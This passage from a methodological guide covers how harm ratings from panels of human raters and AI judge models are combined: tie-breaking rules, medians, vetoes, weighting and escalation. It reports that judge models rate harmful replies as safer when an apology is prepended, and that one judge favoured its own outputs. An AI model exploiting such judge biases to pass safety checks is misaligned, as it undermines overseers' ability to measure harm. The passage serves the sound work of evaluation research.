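Like a rounded mean, the median of the tied values can be a score that no rater chose, such as the 3 it gives D. GLAIR's library instead settles tied votes with the median of the whole panel, which gives D and E a 4. This rule is sensible for ordered ratings, but it raises the question of why the evaluator doesn't use the median for every item.

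Asking another rater is the only convention that adds evidence, and it takes little extra work if only tied items need one. It doesn't always break the tie, since a sixth rating of 4 would turn both D and E into three-way ties. If the sixth rating resembles a random draw from the existing five, it settles the tie four times out of five.

*Safety Direction Adapter* gives the casting vote to a judge already on the panel, which counts that judge's opinion twice and adds no new evidence. This is easier to defend if the evaluator knows which judge is most accurate. *SynthAVE* measured the judges' accuracy on a checked subset and follows the most accurate of the tied judges, but still recommends sending such cases to people.

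An evaluator who needs only a harmful-or-not verdict can apply the threshold to each rating before counting votes, which prevents ties on an odd panel. D and E are then harmful by three votes to two, and B is harmless by the same margin, the same verdicts the median gives. Inspect has a reducer for this called `at_least`, which checks whether at least k scores reach a chosen value, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*.

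### Tie rules in published studies

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models repeat bad advice from a clinician. A clinician rated the potential harm of 259 pieces of bad advice on a five-level World Health Organization scale from "none" to "death", and a second clinician independently rated 114 of them. The two agreed on 89 (78.1%). Lopez and colleagues gave the other 25 the more severe label.

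With two raters, every disagreement is a tie, so the rule settled more than a fifth of the items that both clinicians rated. It also gave those 114 items two chances to get a severe label, while the other 145 had only one, so equally dangerous advice tends to look worse if a second clinician rated it. The distortion is probably small, because most disagreements seem to have been minor. Agreement beyond chance was 0.72 when only exact matches counted and 0.88 when near misses got partial credit.

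Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,396 segments of Punjabi songs in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*. Four annotators all rated 158 of the segments, and one annotator rated each of the rest. If the four split two against two on whether a segment was toxic, Kaur and colleagues labelled it toxic as "the more conservative outcome". For severity, they counted only the annotators who had called the segment toxic, and chose the higher level in a tie.

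The two cautious rules compound each other. Suppose two annotators rate a segment harmless, one rates it mildly toxic and one severely toxic. The segment is labelled toxic under the first rule and severe under the second, although three of the four annotators rated it harmless or mild. If "harmless" were the bottom level of the severity scale, even the upper median would be only "mild". The effect on the dataset is limited because shared segments make up 6.6% of it.

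Kaur and colleagues used a fixed order of annotators to break ties for two other labels, sentiment and whether the toxicity was explicit or implicit. No answer is more cautious than another for these labels, so a fixed order does less damage, though it gives one annotator's habits extra weight.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system that detects harmful German tweets by combining the votes of nine fine-tuned language models. This system instead gives ties to the class with the lowest number, which is the harmless one. A reasonable argument for this rule is that 96.8% of the training tweets in the violence task were harmless, so an evenly divided vote may well concern a harmless tweet. But models trained on those tweets may already have learned to expect harmless ones, in which case the rule counts the high share of harmless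 tweets twice.

The system came first in all four tasks of the competition, but this does not show that its tie rule was right. Two of the tasks had only two classes, so nine votes could not tie. In the winning entry for a third task, on attitudes to the democratic order, three of the nine models could not vote for the harmless class, so the tie rule partly offset the panel's bias against that class.

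de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, broke ties alphabetically. They tested their method with eleven language models on labels such as news topics and the purpose of scientific citations, where alphabetical order favours nothing in particular. With harm labels it would. "Safe" comes before "unsafe", so a tie would make an output safe, but "harmful" comes before "harmless", so with those labels the same tie would make it harmful. The five levels that Lopez and colleagues used run alphabetically as death, mild, moderate, none, severe. A tie between "death" and "mild" would go to "death", and a tie between "none" and "severe" to "none".

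Such choices can reverse a finding. In an experiment in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a judge model voted four times on which of two responses was better, and each vote could name either response, declare a tie or be unreadable. For a Qwen judge and 40 items, the same stored votes gave three different changes in measured accuracy: −1.88 percentage points when the most common kind of vote won, +7.97 when the rule also picked a winner in splits of two against two, and −4.69 when the rule ignored tied and unreadable votes. Under the last rule, a response can win with one vote out of four if two of the others are ties and the third is unreadable.

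### What the software does

Inspect now defaults to a strict majority for panels of judge models. An unreadable grade counts as a withheld vote and doesn't shrink the panel, so if two of five grades are unreadable, the other three must all agree. Inspect takes the mean of repeated runs by default, so an evaluator who uses both features with their defaults gets two aggregation rules.

The earlier rule, still available as "mode", took the most common grade and broke ties by the order in which the evaluator had listed the models. Moving a strict judge from last place to first could change the results even if every rating stayed the same. The new default does not depend on this arbitrary order, and it stores the individual votes so that others can check them.

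A strict majority rule scores only A, C and F, leaving the other three items unscored. UK AISI excludes unscored items from Inspect's metrics, so the harmful rate would be two out of three, or 67%. Counting the unscored items as harmless gives 33%, and counting them as harmful gives 83%. Unscored items are also unlikely to resemble the rest, since raters disagree most at intermediate to high levels of harm. An evaluator should at least report how many items went unscored, and ideally the rate under both assumptions.

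MLflow, a platform for developing and evaluating machine-learning systems, has a function called `majority_vote` that returns the most common value. It settles ties by sorting the tied values as text and taking the first. On a scale from 1 to 5, this picks the least severe of the tied ratings, so D scores 1 and E scores 3. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rule is inconsistent. It settles a tie between 8 and 9 as 8, the milder rating, but a tie between 9 and 10 as 10, the more severe one, because "10" comes before every number from 2 to 9 in text order.

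True-or-false verdicts have a subtler problem. "False" sorts before "True", so when four judges split two against two, the result is False. The output then passes if the evaluator named the field "harmful" and fails if the field is called "safe". The same four opinions can therefore produce opposite verdicts depending on the field's name, which was probably chosen without ties in mind.

According to a comment in MLflow's code, the function is unsuitable for continuous numbers, and the mean, minimum or maximum is a better choice. MLflow has no built-in median function, so someone with ordinal ratings has to write one. If any judge returns nothing, the built-in functions raise an error instead of combining the remaining ratings.

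General statistics packages also disagree about ties:

- Python's `mode` function returns the first of the tied values that it meets in the data. A documentation note, Python's *bpo-35892*, explains how to get the smallest or the largest instead, by applying `min` or `max` to the output of `multimode`.
- pandas returns all the modes in ascending order, so code that takes the first one gets the least severe rating.
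- The documentation for an older release of SciPy specifies the smallest value.
- According to a survey of other packages in Python's *Fix awkwardness of statistics.mode() for multimodal datasets*, MATLAB also returns the smallest, while Maple and Mathematica take the first.

For item D, pandas gives a 1 if the code takes the first mode, while Python gives a 1 or a 5, depending on which rating the file lists first. If someone sorts the ratings in ascending order before storing them, Python also returns the least severe of the tied ratings.

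These defaults are largely matters of programming convenience. In the discussion of Python's function, a developer posting as rhettinger (2019) explained that SciPy returns the smallest mode because an underlying function happens to sort its output. The developer also argued that it doesn't matter which mode a function returns as long as the choice is deterministic. That is fair for general-purpose software, but on a harm scale, always picking the smallest mode settles every tie in favor of the more lenient rating, which can lower the harmful rate.

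### Keeping only the items on which most ratings agree

One study seems to support leaving contested items unscored to improve quality. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge model's scores depend on the wording of its instructions. They wrote five versions of each prompt, meant to be equivalent, and combined the five resulting scores in four ways. They then measured how well each combined score correlated with human scores on three datasets.

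They use "majority" for the mode and "plurality" for more than 50% agreement, which reverses the usual meanings. MLflow's `majority_vote` and the majority votes used by Steigerwald and colleagues and by de-Marcos and colleagues also pick the most common label, which need not exceed 50%, so a reader has to check how each source defines "majority".

| Dataset | Mode | Mean | Over 50% agreement, other items dropped | Over 50% agreement, mean for other items |
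|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Keeping only items with more than 50% agreement gave the highest correlation on all three datasets, and Subasic and colleagues conclude that this kind of consensus filters out noise from poorly worded prompts. But the rule drops items whose five scores were scattered, and these are probably harder to score, so any method would look better without them. Across all tasks with more than two possible scores, only 58.73% of cases had a strict majority, so the rule would discard about two cases in five.

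The last column offers a partial check, because it keeps every item and uses the mean where no score has a majority. Averaged over the three datasets, its correlation is 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the mean and 0.60 for the rule that drops items. The average advantage over the mean therefore shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01 when items without a majority are included. On Upheld, the combined rule keeps most of its lead, but on the other two datasets it does worse than the plain mean. Mixing whole-number scores with means could itself lower the correlation, so a cleaner test would be to calculate the mean's correlation on only the items that have a strict majority.

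The mode's correlation was 0.07 to 0.11 lower than the mean's on all three datasets. This comparison drops no items, so it is better evidence about the rules themselves. But none of the datasets measured harm, and correlation again favours finer scores.

Dropping items is a bigger problem in a safety evaluation than in a test of correlation. An output that splits the panel may be harmful in a way that only some raters recognise, and dropping it evaluates the model as if it had never produced that output.

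An evaluator who wants a strict majority of five ratings can save money by stopping as soon as three match, because the remaining ratings cannot overturn that majority. In the study, the first three prompts were enough in 37.68% of the cases with more than two possible scores.

### Ranking items that share a median

The median creates ties between items. For example, C, D, E and F all score 4. An evaluator can use the mean to rank them, but this assumes equal distances between categories.

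In the 2000s, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed majority judgment, a method that needs only the order of the categories. They designed it for elections and competitions in which voters or judges grade each candidate. To separate candidates with the same median, the method removes one median grade from each and finds the median of the grades that remain. It repeats this until the medians differ.

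Removing one grade from an odd number of grades leaves an even number, so the method needs a rule for choosing between the two middle grades. Balinski and Laraki take the worse of the two. A candidate whom two judges both call "good" therefore ranks above one whom they call "excellent" and "acceptable". On a harm scale, the worse grade is the more severe one, so their lower median becomes the upper median, and using the lower one would reverse the rule.

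| Item | Ratings | Median | After removing one median | After removing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1, 1, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| F | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The second median separates C from the others, and the third separates D, E and F from each other, so the order from most to least severe is F, E, D, C. The mean also puts F first and E second but leaves C and D tied at 3.2. If the evaluator took the milder of the two middle ratings instead, C would rank above D, so the choice between them still matters when one panel is much more divided than the other.

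Renumbering the categories can't change this ranking, and two panels of the same size tie only if they contain exactly the same ratings. The method also keeps the original medians, so C, D, E and F all stay at 4 and the harmful rate doesn't change.

However, majority judgment inherits a weakness from the median: adding the same ratings to two items can reverse their ranking. Suppose one item has the ratings 1, 3 and 3 and another has 2, 2 and 5. Their medians are 3 and 2, so the first ranks as more severe. Two more raters then give both items a 5. The first item's median is still 3, but the second's rises to 5, so the order reverses. This cannot happen with means if both items have the same number of ratings, because the new ratings raise both totals by the same amount.

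## Telling a mistaken rating from a warning about real harm

Four raters gave item A a 1 and the fifth gave it a 5. The mode and the median are both 1, as they would be if the fifth rater had also given a 1. The 5 raises the mean only to 1.8, while the maximum, which takes the highest rating as the score, is 5. Which score is best depends on whether the fifth rater made a mistake or was the only one to notice a real danger. The ratings are the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to look for other evidence.

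### Checking an outlying rating

The quickest check is whether the rating is an opinion at all, or just a number that software filled in for an unreadable answer.

If the rating is genuine, the rater's reasons may explain it. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three judge models score replies to people in distress. One user was venting anger, and the assistant advised calling the emergency services if anyone might get hurt. One judge took this advice as a sign of possible violence and gave the reply a 2 for empathy on a scale from 0 to 5, while the other two gave it a 5. The misunderstanding is clear when that judge's reasons are read next to the conversation.

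Reasons and scores don't always match, though. In another conversation, the same judge named a safety failure in its reasons but did not reflect it in its score. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and that language models' explanations may be no better. A reason is most useful when it points to something in the output that others can check, such as a dangerous dose.

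Asking the rater again can expose a slip. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven judge models repeatedly choose the safer of two responses, at a setting meant to remove randomness. Between 0% and 5.7% of the choices changed, depending on the judge. If a rating changes from 5 to 1 on the second run, the 5 was probably noise or a close call, but a rater who gives a 5 both times may still be repeating a mistake.

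A rater's record can help distinguish a mistaken rating from a warning about real harm. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a study of chatbot safety ratings, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly. They inspected these raters' responses by hand before excluding 31 raters. The manual check matters because a perceptive rater may also disagree with the others unusually often.

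Check items, whose severity the evaluator already knows, test more directly whether a rater is being careful. They work best when the correct rating is obvious, because a rater who disagrees with the experts on a borderline item may just have a different view, while one who rates a bread recipe as extremely harmful is careless.

A rough calculation shows how much the rater's record matters. Suppose 1 in 100 of the outputs that the other four raters call harmless contains a serious harm, and the fifth rater gives a 5 to 80% of those. If this rater also gives a 5 to 2% of the harmless outputs, every 100 outputs produce an average of 0.8 correct 5s and 1.98 false ones, so a 5 is right 29% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a 5 is right only 7% of the time, and with a rate of 0.2%, 80% of the time. A 29% chance of serious harm easily justifies ten minutes of an expert's time, but not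 a final score of 5.

### A lenient judge on a panel of three

An outlying rating can also be too mild. In Keeman and Keeman's study, one of the three AI judges was often too lenient. The judges were gpt-5.4-mini (GPT), claude-sonnet-4-6 (Claude) and gemini-2.5-flash (Gemini). They scored 3,000 messages that models from the same three companies had written in 20 scripted scenarios about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each judge scored every message on six qualities, including how well it handled a crisis. Higher scores meant safer messages, the reverse of a severity scale.

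The table shows how often each judge's score was low enough to count as a failure.

| Quality and failure threshold | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling, below 2.5 | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Boundaries, below 2.0 | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Advice, below 3.0 | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

These rates show that Gemini was the most lenient judge, but not that it was wrong. To find out which judge was closest to a human expert, Keeman and Keeman used a psychologist's ratings of 173 messages. On crisis handling, Gemini scored 1.89 points higher than the psychologist on average, while GPT scored 0.11 lower and Claude 0.40 lower. Gemini's leniency raised the average of the three judges to 0.26 points above the psychologist's score. GPT and Claude alone would have averaged about 0.26 below it, which is no closer, but scoring too low is safer for a screening tool. The psychologist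 scored crisis handling for only about 11 messages, so these figures are uncertain.

In the worst case, a user was holding blades, and the assistant replied warmly but offered no crisis resources and did not involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave this reply a 5 for crisis handling, and the three judges' average was above 3, so the reply passed.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that equal-weight averaging is unsafe for clinical judging. Their evidence is strongest for crisis handling. On boundaries, the average was 0.10 points below the psychologist's rating, closer than any single judge. This was because the judges' errors partly cancelled out. On advice, Gemini was the closest of the three judges.

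They did not report results for a median, which would have limited Gemini's influence. When the lenient judge gives the highest of three scores, the median is the higher of the other two, no matter how high the lenient score is. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 5 have a mean of 3, which passes, and a median of 2, which fails. But scores of 2, 3 and 5 pass under both rules, although one of the two stricter judges saw a failure. If one judge almost never sees failures, an item fails under the median only when both of the other judges fail it.

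A median might not have caught the reply to the user with the blades. Since the average was above 3 and Gemini gave a 5, the other two scores added up to more than 4. The higher of those two, which is the median, was therefore above 2 and could have been on either side of the 2.5 threshold. A median would certainly have failed for empathy, because the psychologist gave the reply a 0 and even the strictest judge gave it a 4.

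Keeman and Keeman used a weighted average instead of a median, with different weights for each quality, and gave Gemini only 10% of the weight on crisis handling. On average, the scores went from 0.26 above the psychologist's to 0.14 below. However, the psychologist's ratings had informed the weights, so the same ratings can't test them fairly. Keeman and Keeman then trained a smaller model to reproduce the weighted scores. It detected 92% of the crises that the weighted scores identified, but only 49% of the failures. It gave the reply about the blades exactly 2.5 for crisis handling, which still does not count as a failure.

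Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini favoured its own messages, scoring them 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Much of this gap reflects general leniency, since Gemini scored all 3,000 messages about 0.70 points higher on average than the others did. Claude scored its own messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored all messages about 0.64 points lower, so it was less strict with its own messages than with messages in general. An evaluator who checks a judge for favouritism should allow for how strict that judge is overall.

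### What one expert can settle

Keeman and Keeman acknowledge the limits of relying on one psychologist, who also helped design the scoring instrument. The psychologist admitted to being lenient about medical advice and about boundaries during a crisis. Keeman and Keeman followed the judges on those two qualities and the psychologist on empathy, taking the stricter side each time. This is a sensible policy for a screening tool, but it means the final scores partly reflect a preference for caution.

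An AI response's rating could depend heavily on which expert an evaluator asks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then rated 360 AI responses on eight qualities. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

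Some of this disagreement was predictable. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, and explained in an interview that a high score required the response to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4. Neither was careless, and having them rate the responses again would not resolve the disagreement.

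A single expert can therefore show that a judge is far from one qualified opinion and identify outputs worth rechecking. Only several experts can show whether the judge is outside the range of reasonable opinion. The gap of 1.89 points for Gemini is large, but the two psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries differed by 1.69.

### How the choice of raters can decide the score

Larger panels can show whether disagreement follows a pattern. Homan and colleagues discuss a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait for the user to return. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence in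 the United States explains the difference.

The mode for all 104 raters is "unsafe", but most evaluators can't afford a panel of that size. If an evaluator picked five of the White raters at random, there would be a 23% chance that at least three of them had called the conversation unsafe. The chance would be 86% for five of the Black raters and 66% for five drawn from all 104. The mode would depend largely on which raters were picked, and the evaluator might not realize it.

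*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites an experiment in which changing the make-up of a jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. A shift of that size could easily change the result of a comparison between two models. This is one striking example, though, so it doesn't show how often the choice of raters matters.

Patterned disagreement can have causes other than group differences. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreement caused by raters misunderstanding the task, by instructions that allow several readings, and by real differences in values. They studied 350 conversations from the same research programme as Homan and colleagues' data. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict "unsafe" labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the chatbot changed the subject. They then compared the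 rules each model learned with those of a model trained on expert labels.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should reduce this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question instead of refusing. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point, so these raters may have had a point. The right response is to clarify the policy and keep the raters.

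Ratings also differed between groups. For example, raters with a college education objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, while those with less education did not. For most groups, the models identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe, so a majority vote would hide those warnings.

These models are useful for finding possible explanations, but they don't prove why anyone gave a rating. Oesterling and colleagues used 123 raters per conversation, while Homan and colleagues had kept only 104, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from raters excluded as unreliable in the earlier study.

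Raters may also use the numbers on a severity scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used severity ratings from 0 to 4, given to AI-generated images by people of different ages, genders and ethnicities, to test whether a higher score from one group made it more likely that a reference group also saw harm. The link was weakest for Latino and East Asian raters when the reference group was trained experts, and for Black raters when it was the rest of the crowd.

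The same people can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on the standard. Judging raters by their agreement with the crowd would have given Black raters less influence, although they did not stand out as unreliable by the experts' standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

### Errors that most raters share

In item A, the four ratings of 1 might be the mistaken ones. If an output has a feature that makes most judges underrate its harm, the mode, median and mean will all be too low.

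Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology is such a feature. They added one to the beginning of responses to unsafe requests and changed nothing else, so a harmful response might apologize and refuse, then comply anyway. They asked each of their eleven judges which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie, but nine of the judges preferred the apologetic version by at least 39 percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo preferring it by 97. Only one judge, Command R, clearly preferred the version without an apology.

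In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models, and only one model's responses had the added apology. The apology raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. The order of the two responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried three juries that decided by majority vote. The best had only three members, chosen partly because two of them had opposite preferences for the first or second response. It was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. A majority vote can cancel opposite biases but not one that most of the jury shares, so the effect of apologies is unsurprising. Two of the three members had preferred the apologetic version by 46 and 66 points when voting alone.

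The earlier figures on effective panel size suggest that adding more judges helps only a little. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that larger groups of judges were less biased in rating sentiment and toxicity, but adding a second judge produced the biggest gain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompts did not remove their shared errors.

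*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows that judge models can all agree and still be wrong. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine judges disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. A lone 5 against four 1s is therefore stronger evidence than it looks if the 1s come from similar judge models, especially if the 5 comes from a person.

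Mental-health evaluation shows the same problem. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that judge models systematically gave higher ratings than human experts did. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people showing signs of psychosis and found that a single judge agreed with the human consensus slightly better than a jury did. An evaluator can find shared errors only by checking the panel against something outside it, such as expert ratings or pairs of outputs that differ in one irrelevant feature.

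### Letting a minority decide

If most raters might miss a harm, an evaluator can let a minority of raters set the item's score. If the score is the maximum rating, one high rating is enough to make it high. The high quantile derived earlier, for evaluators who consider missed harms three times as bad as false alarms, requires two high ratings out of five.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and each of five raters recognises a harmful output 40% of the time. Each rater also mistakenly gives 5% of the harmless outputs a 4 or a 5, and the raters err independently. The table shows how the rules would perform, and their results for the six example items.

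| Ratings of 4 or 5 needed | Example items classed as harmful | Harmful outputs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (maximum) | All six | 46 of 50 | 215 |
| Two (fourth-lowest rating) | B, C, D, E, F | 33 of 50 | 21 |
| Three (median) | C, D, E, F | 16 of 50 | 1 |

The maximum catches nearly every harmful output, but more than four out of five of its alarms are false. The median rarely raises a false alarm but misses two thirds of the harmful outputs. Requiring two high ratings is a reasonable compromise here, although it still does not flag item A.

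The maximum gets less useful as the panel grows. With twenty raters instead of five, 64% of the harmless outputs would receive at least one mistaken high rating. A larger panel also makes the median more likely to miss harms that fewer than half of all raters recognise.

Keeman and Keeman's data give a small example, because their judges also marked whether each conversation showed a crisis. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of the 173 messages. The judges' combined verdict missed 3 of these and raised 7 alarms that the psychologist did not share. Claude alone missed 2 and raised 15 such alarms, so a rule that accepted an alarm from any judge would have missed at most 2 and raised at least 15. That might be worthwhile if a person reviews every alarm, but it would greatly inflate a published rate.

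Outlying high harm ratings from judge models are not reliably right, either. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a judge model's ratings with those of clinicians in 1,350 pairs. Only the clinician rated the potential for harm as high in 4.5% of the pairs, and only the judge did in 3.9%.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a minority veto, which rejects an output if a set number of judges object. Its 14 judge models assessed feedback on students' computer programs. This is not a safety task, but the judges had a relevant weakness, in that most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a veto by any four judges caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

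About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In every 1,000 pieces, the veto would therefore reject about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and about 42 of the 925 valid ones. Nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong, and it would miss more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that the veto worked best with four objections, and another task might need a different number.

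The veto handled missing answers better than a rule that required eight judges to approve, because an unreadable answer counted against the feedback under that rule but had no effect under the veto. For harm ratings, this is a drawback because a judge that fails to answer can't object.

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI fitness coaches, uses a safety override instead. It takes a weighted average of three judges' scores, but changes the result to zero if at least two judges report a serious safety violation. Separating safety from quality is a good idea, because good writing then can't make up for dangerous advice. Requiring two judges protects against false alarms, but a danger that only one judge notices doesn't trigger the override, so it treats a case like item A exactly as the median does.

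### Giving reliable raters more weight

Another option is to give each rater a weight that reflects their record. Suppose the raters only decide whether an output is harmful, their errors are independent, and harmful and harmless outputs are equally common. If a rater is right with probability p in both cases, the best weight for their vote is

ln(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. Four of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 2.48, so the strong rater would outvote them and item A would count as harmful. If the four were each right 70% of the time, their combined weight would be 3.39 and the item would count as harmless.

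The difficulty is finding out how accurate the raters are. Dawid and Skene proposed a well-known method in 1979 for estimating this without knowing the correct answers. It starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, and estimates how often each rater confuses one category with another. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

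This works well for finding careless raters whose errors are unrelated. But if most of the panel overlooks a kind of harm, the method is likely to treat the one rater who sees it as error-prone and give that person less weight. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights, because weighting can't add information that the judges lack.

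Weights based on expert-checked items are safer if the experts represent the people whose judgement should count. The evaluator should calculate these weights separately for each type of harm where possible. Gemini was the furthest of the three judges from the psychologist on crisis handling but the closest on advice, so a single weight would have misrepresented it.

An evaluator who only needs to estimate the harmful rate can correct the share of outputs flagged instead of each label. If a judge catches 40% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it should flag 6.75% of a set in which 5% are harmful. The evaluator can reverse this calculation to estimate the true rate from the flagged share. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with human labels for the outputs of five models. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage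 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. The correction assumes that judges make errors at the same rate for every model they assess, and it doesn't identify which outputs are harmful.

### Sending disputed items to a person

Escalating an item means sending it to a human reviewer instead of letting a formula decide. A simple rule is to escalate every item whose median is below the threshold but that has at least one rating of 4 or 5. In the six-item example, this would send A and B to a reviewer. A single 5 then prompts a review instead of deciding the item's score, as it would if the score were the maximum rating.

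The main drawback of reviewing high ratings is the time it takes. In the example with 1,000 outputs, 261 have at least one rating of 4 or 5, and the median already classes about 17 of those as harmful. Reviewing the other 244 at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours and give the reviewer a chance to find 30 harmful outputs that the median had missed. An evaluator with less time could start with the high ratings from raters who have the fewest recorded false alarms, or with the types of harm that would do the most damage.

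Escalation can't catch a harm that every rater misses, because such an item gets no high ratings. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges gave the same wrong label to 29 items, and nothing in the votes indicated a problem. An evaluator should therefore also send the reviewer a random sample of the items on which the panel agreed.

The choice of reviewer also affects the verdict. If the two psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries had each reviewed the disputed items, they would often have reached opposite verdicts. For serious cases, it is better to have two or more experts rate the item independently before discussing it, and to record any remaining disagreement.

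Reviewing only lone high ratings also pushes the harmful rate upward. The reviewer can move items such as A into the harmful group, but never sees items that three mistaken raters put there. To estimate the rate fairly, the evaluator also has to check some of the items above the threshold.

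## Testing the choice and reporting it

The rules and conventions covered so far can give the same six items a harmful rate anywhere from 33% to 100%. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the ratings can therefore influence the result, perhaps without meaning to. It is safer to choose the rule and conventions before seeing the ratings, store every rating, and report how much those choices changed the result.

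### Before the results come in

Before seeing any results, an evaluator should write down the aggregation rule, the severity threshold, the tie convention and the treatment of missing ratings. With five ratings per item, a workable policy for a missing rating is to ask for it once more and leave it out if that fails. The evaluator then takes the upper median if four ratings remain, and sends the item to a person if fewer remain.

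According to UK AISI, an evaluator can record part of this plan in Inspect by naming the headline metric and the reducer in the task's definition. Inspect then writes both to the log. If the named metric or reducer doesn't exist in the results, Inspect logs a warning and reports its default headline instead, so the log is worth checking.

Every later step needs the individual ratings. Most of Inspect's reducers discard them, but the `collect` reducer keeps each judge's rating in a list. For human raters, the file should also record who gave each rating, because a rater's severity affects all of their ratings.

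### Comparing rules on trusted labels

The next step is to apply the candidate rules to expert-labelled items, counting missed harms and false alarms separately so that they can be weighted differently.

Only the items on which two rules disagree can show which rule is better. Suppose experts label 200 items, and the median and the mean give different verdicts on 20 of them. If the median is right on 13 and the mean on 7, that is weak evidence, because coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 26% of the time. The median would have to be right on 15 of the 20 for that probability to fall below 5%. An evaluator with little expert time should therefore ask for labels on the disputed items first (C and D among the six examples). To estimate a rule's overall error rate, the evaluator also needs labels on a random sample of items.

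The test should also match how the evaluator will use the score. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of harmful content in models' reasoning and final answers, compared judge models with three people on 80 samples. Judges' and people's ratings of final answers on the full 1-to-5 severity scale had a correlation of 0.820. For verdicts at the paper's threshold for unsafe content, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance between two raters, was 0.741. Reporting both is good practice because raters can agree closely on the scale and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. But both figures are averages over pairs of individual raters, so they validate the judges and not a rule for combining their ratings.

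*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) validated a combined score. The benchmark tests models that handle both text and images, and three judge models rate the risk of each output from 0 to 3. The average of the judges' ratings correlated at 0.962 with the average of three people's ratings.

This is good evidence that averaged judges can rank models much as people do. It doesn't help much in choosing between the mean and the median, because Lee and colleagues did not test a median. Their correlation also covers only 20 points, each an average over at least 150 outputs from one model on one type of task. Averaging so many outputs hides most of the single-item errors on which the two rules differ. Even combining judges helped very little, since the best single judge reached 0.961.

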